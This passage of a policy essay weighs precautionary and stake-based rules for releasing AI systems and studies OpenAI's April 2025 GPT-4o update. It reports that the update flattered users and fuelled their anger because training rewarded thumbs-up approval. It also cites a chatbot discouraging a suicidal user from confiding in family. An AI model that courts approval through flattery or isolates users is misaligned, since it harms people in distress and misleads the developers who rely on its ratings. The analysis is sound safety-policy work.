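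If the system would save no lives, how long the assessment should take depends on whether conveniences can outweigh deaths, which is the dispute about Jones and the World Cup. Suppose that 100 million users would each gain 50p a week from the system, or £50 million in total. At HSE's value, that is equivalent to 50 lives a week. A consequentialist who accepts this conversion should allow little more than a day for the assessment, while someone who thinks that conveniences can't outweigh deaths would allow months.

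The consequentialist's deadline is often too short, though, even by consequentialist reasoning. Users can usually keep the old version during the assessment. If the old version already gives them 45p of the 50p, they lose only a tenth as much from a week's delay, and the deadline becomes about 11 days. A new product also starts with few users, and a developer can do much of the assessment while it is still building the system.

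### The parts of a precautionary principle

These calculations all need a probability, such as the 20 per cent chance of a fault, and before a release there may be no good basis for estimating one. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. People proposed it partly because regulators had so often waited too long for proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

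The precautionary principle has many versions, but the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a required response. If an activity might cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence reaches a certain level, someone must take a certain precaution. The versions differ in the kind of harm, the level of evidence and the precaution they specify.

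| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | A threat, even without established cause and effect | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
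| Strong principle that Cass Sunstein attacks | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculation is enough | Regulate, even at high cost |
| Stephen Gardiner's core principle | Unacceptable outcomes | A realistic threat of unknown probability | Choose the option with the best worst case |

The governments at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle, which only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The history of asbestos suggests that not everyone follows even weak versions, although Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers them trivial because he thinks everyone already does. Under the Rio rule, a company could not justify leaving its chatbot untested by saying that nobody has proved chatbots cause suicides. OpenAI also could not place the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to slow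 down, as Brundage feared it was doing.

The scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, went further by shifting the burden of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that a company has to show its product is safe up to some threshold, instead of its opponents having to show it is dangerous up to some threshold. Critics often take the shift to require proof of complete safety, which is a misconception according to the encyclopedia.

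Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, argues that requiring a company to show its product is safe gives it a reason to investigate the product, while letting it sell until someone else shows harm gives it a reason not to. This is especially important for AI because the developer controls the model and the records of its conversations, so outsiders often can't do the research themselves. Arcuri would have opponents first provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and would then require the company to provide information about its product.

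Drug regulators use the best-developed system of this kind. In the United States, a company must test a new drug in the laboratory and then on people under supervision before selling it, and must keep watching for harms afterwards. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks of this sort suit older AI systems better than large language models, and that governments should regulate particular applications instead. This is a good objection to relying on a single safety test for a general-purpose model, but a much weaker one to assessing a particular use, such as a companion for lonely teenagers.

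### When precaution is justified

Sunstein's main objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. If releasing a medical chatbot might kill someone, and withholding it might too, the principle forbids both. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, applies the objection to AI and adds Sunstein's explanation for the principle's appeal. People dislike losses more than they like gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook what they would lose without it.

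The objection succeeds against the strong principle in the table, which hardly anyone defends. Most versions require some credible evidence of serious harm, and the dangers of acting and waiting are rarely equal. A teenager who gets a homework helper three months late loses very little compared with one who dies. With the medical chatbot, the two dangers may well be equal, and then the principle can't settle the matter by itself.

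The philosopher Gardiner tried to specify when worst-case reasoning makes sense. He started with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin favors the first, even when the 15 is almost certain. Gardiner would use it only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

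Delaying a companion chatbot for teenagers by three months plausibly meets all four of Gardiner's conditions. Nobody knows how often the chatbot would deepen a user's despair, three months' earlier access would bring little benefit, a death is unacceptable, and similar products have already given cause for concern. A permanent ban is much harder to justify under the condition about gains, because lonely teenagers might lose something they value a great deal. Delaying a medical chatbot in a region with hardly any doctors fails that condition even if the delay is short, because earlier access would save lives. So Gardiner's conditions can justify assessing a product first without justifying a permanent ban.

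The condition about gains also makes the precautionary principle depend on the moral argument. Someone who thinks enough small conveniences can outweigh a death will say that even three months of them matter a lot, and that the condition therefore fails. The principle then gives that person no reason to wait.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportional, which he defines as consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that a version of the principle never recommend a precaution that it also recommends against. Efficiency requires decision-makers to choose the least burdensome of the precautions that remain. A rule that developers must withhold any system that could conceivably cause a death is inconsistent for medical AI, because withholding the system could conceivably cause a death too. A rule that requires developers to simulate long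 conversations with users in crisis, when credible evidence suggests a danger, is usually consistent, because a few weeks of simulation seldom pose a comparable threat to anyone. It is also much less burdensome than a ban.

Steel also looked at whether regulators have been too cautious in the past, and found that delays in responding to early warnings had often led to serious and lasting harm. In many supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as warning labels on products containing the sweetener saccharin. His examples come mainly from health and the environment, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they count against the idea that precaution is usually excessive.

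Much of the writing on precaution and AI concerns catastrophe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states under international law to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The stakes are far lower when a chatbot might harm a few of its users, but in other respects the case for precaution is easier to make, because there is more evidence that the harm can happen and developers can test for it cheaply.

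### Permitting innovation by default

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) argues that governments should generally let people experiment with new technology without asking permission. His main reason is that precaution prevents trial and error. Regulators can't foresee most failures, so rules made in advance will forbid harmless products and still miss real dangers. Thierer would rely mostly on remedies after something has gone wrong, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

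Thierer makes an exception for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". His examples include autonomous weapons and some police profiling. The list uses "or", so a harm has to meet only one of these conditions. A chatbot that might encourage a suicide therefore seems to qualify, because suicide is a threat to life and a death is irreversible. He also reserves the exception for "the most extreme" controls. An assessment lasting a few weeks isn't extreme, so it should need less justification than those controls.

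Thierer still disagrees with supporters of precaution about the burden of proof. He wants critics to prove that a risk is real, with an analysis that also counts the benefits. He also describes the precautionary principle as requiring innovators to prove that their products "will not cause any theoretical harms", which is stricter than the Wingspread statement. Hansson argues that precaution needs more science than other ways of making decisions, because somebody has to distinguish serious warnings from trivial ones before the evidence is complete.

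Lawsuits could in principle make developers careful without any rule about assessment. A company that expected to pay for every death it caused would test its product thoroughly beforehand. But people can sue only over harms they can trace, and Hansson explains how hard tracing can be. He imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the thousand people exposed to it. The first causes a very rare cancer, so doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so statisticians can detect the effect, but nobody can tell which five patients it harmed. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase that nobody can detect.

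Suicide is more like leukaemia or lung cancer, because it is also common without chatbots. Records of conversations can make some cases clear enough to bring to court, but a company that pays only for those cases will still spend too little on preventing the others.

### What a developer owes before release

The arguments about aggregation focus on death, serious injury and other losses that later payment can't repair. A developer has a duty to assess such a harm before release if it has credible evidence of the danger and plans to expose so many people that at least one case is likely. It has the same duty, even for a smaller release, if the danger would fall mainly on a group it could identify. Harms that users can easily undo don't create this duty.

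How much evidence people need depends on what they will use it for. Hansson gives the example of someone who carefully checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. They may say they know it isn't loaded, but still object if a friend points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger. The European Environment Agency also considers using different strengths of evidence for different purposes a key issue in applying the precautionary principle. Scientists rightly want strong proof of a causal link before they put it in a textbook, but a developer needs much weaker evidence of one when deciding whether to run a test.

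The economist Alan Randall thinks that a precaution should protect people and produce information about the threat, and that the more information it is likely to produce, the less evidence we should need before taking it. By that standard, a few credible reports about similar products and a plausible account of how the harm comes about are enough to justify requiring weeks of simulated conversations. Speculation alone isn't enough, and keeping a product off the market for years would take much stronger evidence.

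An assessment can't prove that a system is safe, since even a long record without harm only puts an upper limit on the risk. But the developer can show that it looked for the harm where it was most likely to occur and took the easy precautions. If the remaining risk falls mostly on certain people, then, as with Hansson's Ms Smith, the developer owes them a reason for exposing them in particular, and the convenience of other users doesn't count as one.

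When a system is likely to save lives, people it could have saved may die during each week of assessment, so the developer should begin with the tests most likely to reveal a fatal fault. The developer may then have to release the system while doubts remain, starting with the patients who would be in most danger without it.

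## Can the stakes be judged before release?

A developer can follow the stake-based approach only if it can tell before release that the stakes are low. That is hard, partly because the developer lacks evidence and partly because the answer depends on how people ask the question. Supporters of precaution also face this difficulty, since they need to know which harms are severe and credible before they can demand an assessment.

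### Learning the stakes from the release

The stake-based approach looks circular. It permits a release because the stakes are low, but the developer learns what the stakes are by releasing the system. This problem arises with any technology that van de Poel calls experimental, meaning one that people have used too little to judge its risks and benefits from experience. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental, but Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. People have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but some of the waste has to be stored safely for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, even after millions of short conversations about homework, a developer knows little about how a chatbot affects someone who confides in it for a year.

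Starting with a small release limits how many people a bad surprise can hurt, but even a small release without deaths can't rule out many deaths in a larger one. Suppose 10,000 people use a new chatbot for a year and it causes no deaths. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one death in about 173,000 user-weeks. If the developer then opened the chatbot to 100 million people, there would be about 580 deaths a week at that rate. A record of n user-weeks without a death can't rule out an average of 3m/n deaths in the next m user-weeks. A second stage with as many user-weeks as the first could therefore cause an average of three deaths, and one with ten times as many could cause 30.

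So a developer can't establish that the stakes are low just by counting deaths, even if it expands the release slowly. To avoid arguing in a circle, it also needs good evidence from simulations and similar products, or limits on what the system can do. It can't infer much about a launch to millions from a clean record in a small trial alone.

### A product with no fixed use

An AI system that sorts job applications has one task, so an assessor knows roughly whom it might harm and how. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain that such a system is easier to assess because the assessor has an obvious target to measure, can list the kinds of input the system will get, and can expect other assessors to reproduce the result. Assessors of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages, because people use the same model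 to write children's stories, draft legal documents, write software and choose whom to hire. The dangers range from unsuitable stories to security holes and discrimination, and no single test covers them all.

The model may also lack the information to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing. A phishing email may look like any other email about an urgent deadline, because the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of never helping a fraudster, the model would have to refuse to write emails. The essay concludes that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying where and how it will be used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but argues that some safeguards belong in the model.

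The reply is right about the harms that matter most in Raine's case. The essay is mainly about misuse, where the damage happens outside the conversation. But when a chatbot discourages a suicidal user from talking to his family, the dangerous part is in the conversation, which the model has in full.

Wang and colleagues want regulators to target uses instead of models, which is broadly how the EU sorts AI systems into risk classes. That works well for a hiring tool but less well for a chatbot, which a teenager can ask about algebra and then about self-harm in the same conversation. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that evidence from one setting is such a poor guide to another that each deployment must generate its own. If that is right, a developer can't conclude that one use of a model is low-stakes because a different use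 was judged to be.

But a developer can judge a release without foreseeing every use, by considering the most dangerous use that it can foresee and hasn't blocked. If one in 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users asks it how much of a medicine to take, 100,000 people could act on a wrong answer, even if the other conversations are harmless. Some uses will still come as a surprise, though fewer than developers might suggest. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

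### Low for whom, and compared with what?

The answer also depends on whose risk is counted. An average can hide the danger to the users most at risk, as it did with the invented chatbot, and it can leave out people who never use the product. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard that names pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates among those with an interest in driverless cars. Suppose driverless taxis cut passenger deaths in a city from eight a year to two but raise pedestrian deaths from two to four. Total deaths fall from ten to six, but the danger doubles for pedestrians, including those who never chose to ride in the taxis.

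The stakes of a release should be judged by the risk to the worst-off group, counting only groups that the developer could recognise beforehand and treat differently. A developer can recognise most children and many users who mention suicide. It can also make a self-driving car recognise pedestrians and slow down near them. But it can't recognise the people who will die. Without this limit, a critic could keep picking out smaller groups at greater risk until only those people were left. Their risk is 100 per cent, so no release that ever kills anyone could count as low-stakes.

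"Low" also needs a fixed standard, which Altman's comparison with future systems doesn't provide. Many developers now compare a release with what already exists. They estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This is a reasonable way to judge what difference a release makes. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine, a model that offers it adds little danger.

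Marginal risk has a serious flaw as a test of whether the stakes are low, though, because the baseline moves with each release. If each new model is 10 per cent more dangerous than the one it replaces, and everyone agrees that 10 per cent is a small increase, then every release passes, but after 20 releases the danger is 6.7 times what it was at the start. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can effectively withdraw once they are available for anyone to download.

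*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers should state any increase in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that a company could excuse its own recklessness by counting the recklessness it expects from competitors as part of the baseline.

The remedy is a fixed limit on risk. Under an American aviation standard that Ziosi and colleagues describe, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't relax that limit by pointing to a rival's less safe aeroplane, or to a more dangerous one that somebody may build in the future.

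### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People usually quantify stakes by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk this way, as the expected magnitude of harm. The method requires a complete list of possible harms and a probability for each.

The economist Frank Knight saw that people often don't know the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Later writers added ignorance, which means not knowing all the possible outcomes. A developer that has counted unsafe replies in a million tests is dealing with risk. If it knows that months of conversation might deepen a user's despair but can't estimate how often, it is dealing with uncertainty. If the chatbot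 is going to cause a harm that nobody has thought of, the developer is ignorant of that harm and leaves it out of any estimate of the total. CFCs, for example, seemed safe until scientists found that these chemicals were damaging the ozone layer.

Even a careful estimate of risk can be badly wrong. Stirling gives an example in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*. Under nuclear regulators' models, a reactor would be expected to have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that would mean less than one release every 2,500 years. But one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have had such releases, and Stirling puts the actual rate at worse than one in 4,000 reactor-years, or about one release a decade. Counting the three Fukushima releases as one, because they came from a single disaster, would roughly halve the observed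 rate, but it would still be more than 100 times the modelled rate.

Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, consider a case in which experts put someone's risk of cancer from a substance at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that their figure is correct. Nobody should call that risk negligible. Carter and Peterson can't find a satisfactory way to combine the two probabilities. Multiplying them makes the risk look smaller the less we trust the estimate, which is backwards.

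A better method is to average the risk if the estimate is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a developer puts each user's yearly risk of death at one in a billion, with a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the estimate is wrong, the risk is one in 100,000. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100,000, which is about one in a million. With 100 million users, the developer's estimate implies one death every ten years, but the average implies 100 deaths a year. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the possibility that the developer is wrong. The method therefore requires a figure for the risk in that case, and often nobody has a good one.

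*Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Dominic Roser's argument that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. He argues that we almost always have some probabilities, and that if weak ones are the best available, we should use them and still take precautions. This is sensible advice for harms a developer has thought of, such as emotional dependence, where a rough guess is much better than leaving the harm out. But nobody can guess the probability of a harm that nobody has described. A developer can prepare for such harms only indirectly, by limiting how many people are exposed to the system, keeping the ability to withdraw it, and looking into complaints that don't fit any category on its list.

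### Stakes that change after release

A developer might judge the stakes correctly at launch and be wrong six months later because the system has gained new abilities. At TED, Altman described AI agents that can click around on a user's computer and use their information. When such a system makes a mistake, he said, "it's much higher stakes", and he mentioned agents that might empty a bank account or delete data. A company can add these abilities to a chatbot that people already use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point more generally: new tools change what a deployed system can do, so evidence about one configuration may not answer important questions about another.

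Other people can also change the stakes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. Users can weaken its safeguards by training it further, and its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past them.

When a harm takes time to develop, growth also increases the number of people exposed before the first cases appear. Suppose a chatbot harms some people after 26 weeks of use, and its number of users doubles every 13 weeks. When the first cases appear, it has four times as many users as at launch, and three-quarters of them haven't used it long enough for the harm to show. The developer sees harm only among the users who started at launch. By then, some users may also depend on the product, so withdrawing it would also cause harm.

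The best reply is to treat the original judgement as provisional and say in advance what would reopen it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes explicit triggers for a new evaluation. For a chatbot, these might include a doubling of users, a memory feature, access to money, or a rise in unsafe replies above a stated rate. A change in what people use the product for, such as ChatGPT's shift towards personal advice, should also count. The developer should write the triggers down before launch, when it has less to lose from them, and choose ones that would be met before anyone is badly hurt.

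Triggers also need consequences. OpenAI says it built revision into its Preparedness Framework so that it wouldn't keep using outdated methods. That is a good reason to allow revision, but a company that can revise its own rules can also relax them just when they start to constrain it.

### Who makes the estimate?

A low estimate of harm lets a developer sell its product sooner, and the developer can reach one without lying. In the example with 100 million users, the developer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its estimate was wrong. If it had put that chance at 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths would have fallen from 100 a year to about ten, even though it had learned nothing new about the product. Stirling warns that interested parties have strong incentives to choose assumptions that produce the number they want.

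A developer may also prefer not to test thoroughly for misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* points out that a company may discover through such testing that its model helps hackers and that it can't prevent this. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model. So AI as Normal Technology recommends that outsiders lead this kind of testing.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts. Depending on the type of risk, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it, and 51 to 78 per cent said the same of halting development or deployment when a model crosses limits set by a third party. Few of the experts worked in industry. The survey also left out much of the difficulty by assuming that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry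 them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them.

Assessors often depend on the companies they assess. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined what it could examine, and might be able to block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power to assess AI systems, and a thorough assessment requires access that developers are reluctant to give.

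Independent assessors can be biased too. AI as Normal Technology noted in the same essay that until recently, much of the evidence that language models increase biological risks came from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations. But an assessor can be useful without being perfectly neutral. If it doesn't profit from the launch and publishes its assumptions, others can at least see which assumptions led to its conclusion.

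### Limiting the stakes by design

A developer can try to make the stakes low instead of estimating them. Engineers do this with driverless cars. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers assess a car for a particular "operational design domain", which specifies such things as road layout, speed limits and weather. A car approved only for slow streets in dry weather might be dangerous on an icy motorway, but that doesn't matter as long as it can't go there. However, researchers working on the safety of the most advanced AI models typically study dangers that aren't tied to a particular setting, such as whether a model could escape human control.

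Uuk and colleagues list similar limits for general-purpose AI. A developer can start with few users and applications, prohibit high-stakes uses and check customers' identities, or withhold functions such as web browsing.

A cap on users is especially useful when no one can predict what will go wrong, because it limits how many users a fault can hurt. If a chatbot has 10,000 users, an unforeseen fault that badly hurts one user in 1,000 will hurt about ten people, whereas with 100 million users it would hurt about 100,000. But the cap doesn't protect people who don't use the product. A single user who gets help making a dangerous pathogen could kill them too, so the developer has to address that danger by limiting what the model can do.

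Excluding particular uses or users is harder than capping how many there are. Forbidding medical advice in the terms of service changes little if the chatbot still gives it. Age limits are also imperfect. If ten million teenagers try to use an adults-only chatbot and the age check wrongly admits 5 per cent of them, the chatbot still has 500,000 teenage users. The developer should judge the stakes by the people who actually use the system.

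Limits also make an AI agent less useful. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), organisations usually get an agent approved by restricting its actions to those that a conventional risk assessment can cover, which confines it to narrow, procedural tasks. Many broader agents never get past the experimental phase, because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that they can't characterise. The paper discusses treating an agent more like an apprentice, who earns trust over time. However, nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable, so a person or company would have to answer for it.

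### Does precaution avoid these problems?

Supporters of precaution have to decide whose view of severity counts. Carter and Peterson describe a construction project that threatens a species of salmon in Alaska. The environmental regulator would consider the loss severe, but the construction company would not. If one person's view is enough to make a loss severe, nearly every loss is severe. If we average everyone's views, the result may hardly depend on the actual damage, because the company will always play it down and the regulator has an interest in stopping the project.

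This is less of a problem for deaths and serious injuries, which are severe whatever a company's interests are, than for harms such as dependence. If a lonely man talks to a chatbot for three hours every night, one observer may think it comforts him, while another may think it keeps him from making friends.

Supporters of precaution also have to say when a threat is credible. *The Idea of Precaution* examines the view that people have a duty to limit possible damage even if they know only that its probability is greater than zero. By itself, that duty would cover almost anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik asks instead for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, which may rest on precedent or analogy. Most supporters would also ignore sufficiently improbable risks, but they then need to be confident that a risk is improbable,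 and a weak estimate doesn't justify that confidence.

Precaution also doesn't help with a harm nobody has imagined, because it depends on someone finding the harm credible. Van de Poel criticises both evidence-based and precautionary approaches for leaving people open to surprise. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) takes a similar middle position, arguing that governments can't wait for definitive proof of every risk but can't use speculation alone to justify broad restrictions.

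Still, the precautionary approach usually requires less knowledge. A developer needs to know only that a harm would be severe and that the evidence for it is credible, not how many people it will affect. Mistakes made through precaution also often do less harm, unless the product would have saved lives during the delay. A developer that wrongly judges the stakes to be low may find out after someone has died.

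### Which problems defeat a stake-based rule?

Revising the judgement later can't fix some versions of the rule. If "low" means only lower than some future danger, or not much worse than a competitor's model, the rule can permit every step on the way to a disaster, so it needs an absolute limit. A rule that relies entirely on expected harm fails when nobody has imagined the harm, so it also needs limits on exposure and on what the system can do. If the developer alone estimates the harm, revising the estimate won't remove the conflict of interest.

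When people disagree about groups, someone has to decide whose losses count. Collecting more data can't settle this, but once someone has decided, a developer can apply the rule to each group.

Circularity, unforeseen uses and changes after release are weaker objections to judging the stakes in advance. They mean that the first judgement can't be final, but a developer can start within strict limits and reassess the system as it grows or changes. This works only if the developer can repair or contain the damage from a wrong first judgement, which it can't do after someone has died or strangers have downloaded the model.

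## What did ChatGPT's release teach, and at what cost?

ChatGPT is the best available test of the stake-based approach, because so many people use it and OpenAI has described several of its failures in detail. OpenAI took days to fix a fault that nearly every user could see. If the Raines' account is right, it took at least 25 weeks to reduce a more dangerous fault, which affected people in long conversations about suicide.

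### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025, thirteen days after Adam Raine died, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health and make them rely on the chatbot too much.

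OpenAI updates a model like this by showing it examples of ideal replies and then using reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

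The April version combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

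### How approval can reward a harm

A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, usually before they have had time to act on it. A man about to resign in a rage may prefer a chatbot that tells him he is right. If he gives that reply a thumbs-up, it is rewarded in training, and the next version will be more likely to tell other angry users that they are right.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the total score for a reply is (1 − w) × quality + w × approval, where w is the weight on users' approval. A candid reply scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply's total is then 1 − 0.6w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w is above about 44 per cent. If w starts at 10 per cent and two changes each add 20 percentage points,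 either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, by 0.82 to 0.69, so engineers who tested each change separately would see nothing wrong. With both changes, w is 50 per cent and the flattering reply is ahead, by 0.75 to 0.70.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with the man who resigns, since he may regret it within a month. It helps much less with someone who has stopped seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company, and who may be satisfied for years.

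### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used fixed sets of questions, had generally looked good. So had its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. But none of OpenAI's checks specifically measured sycophancy, the industry's word for flattery and excessive agreement.

The A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault because training had just taught the model to win users' approval, and the test measured that same approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Testing on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. This is a problem for the argument that developers learn about a system by exposing people to it, since these users' reactions misled OpenAI.

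The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. A flattering model, however, endangers people who have no bad intentions.

OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They talk to each new model before launch, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company that cancelled every launch that made a tester uneasy would launch very little. But OpenAI could have taken a week to find out what was bothering the testers. Users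 already had a working version of GPT-4o, so waiting another week for a change of personality would hardly have affected them.

### A quick correction

OpenAI watched the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was complete about five days after the rollout began. The tight feedback loop that Altman had described to students at Stanford worked in this case.

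Even so, with 500 million weekly users, five days amount to roughly 360 million user-weeks. In its two accounts, OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people acted on a bad reply in that time.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the metrics looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its checks. Because it had concluded that no launch to so many people is small, it also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even subtle changes.

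OpenAI could have learned almost all of this earlier. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. The release revealed a gap between what some people at OpenAI already knew and what the company tested.

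A better example of learning from use is OpenAI's discovery that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year before. No laboratory test could have predicted exactly how fast that would happen, but OpenAI could have noticed the change by studying how people used the existing version, without releasing a worse one.

### How many users are in distress?

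OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how often users show signs of serious mental distress. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The share showing signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was also 0.15 per cent. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

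These are estimates of people in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in the same state without a chatbot, and using one may have helped some of them, particularly if it persuaded them to call a helpline. At the worldwide rate, about 1,500 of any 800 million people die by suicide in an average week. To find out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number among its users, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who don't use it. OpenAI's estimates don't include that comparison.

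The estimates are also fragile, because small errors can greatly distort an estimate of how common a rare condition is. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and an automated detector recognises 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag 135 people correctly and about 100 by mistake, so the estimate would be 0.235 per cent instead of 0.15. OpenAI warned that its figures might change substantially as its methods improved.

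The estimates do establish that people in crisis regularly use ChatGPT. A developer that expects a million such users a week can't reasonably treat them as a surprise, even if they are only one in several hundred users. If OpenAI had made this estimate when ChatGPT had a tenth as many users, it would still have found more than 100,000 people a week with signs of suicidal planning, assuming the same share.

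### Did the replies improve?

In the same post, OpenAI announced that its latest model gave replies that fell short of the company's standards 65 to 80 per cent less often than the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. OpenAI defined good and bad replies with the help of more than 170 clinicians. It then measured the model's performance in real conversations, in clinicians' ratings of replies to difficult conversations, and in deliberately hard automated tests.

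| Subject of the conversation | Fewer poor replies in real use, compared with August | Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Acceptable replies in hard automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

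The clinicians' figures are lower, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was older and worse. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) had reported that GPT-5 already gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65 per cent fall in the same conversations would have brought the total fall since GPT-4o to about 74 per cent, about twice what the clinicians found for psychosis and mania.

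The clinicians were rating unusually difficult conversations, which may explain the difference. But their figures probably deserve more weight, since they don't depend on finding rare conversations among hundreds of millions. However, OpenAI recruited the clinicians, who agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies.

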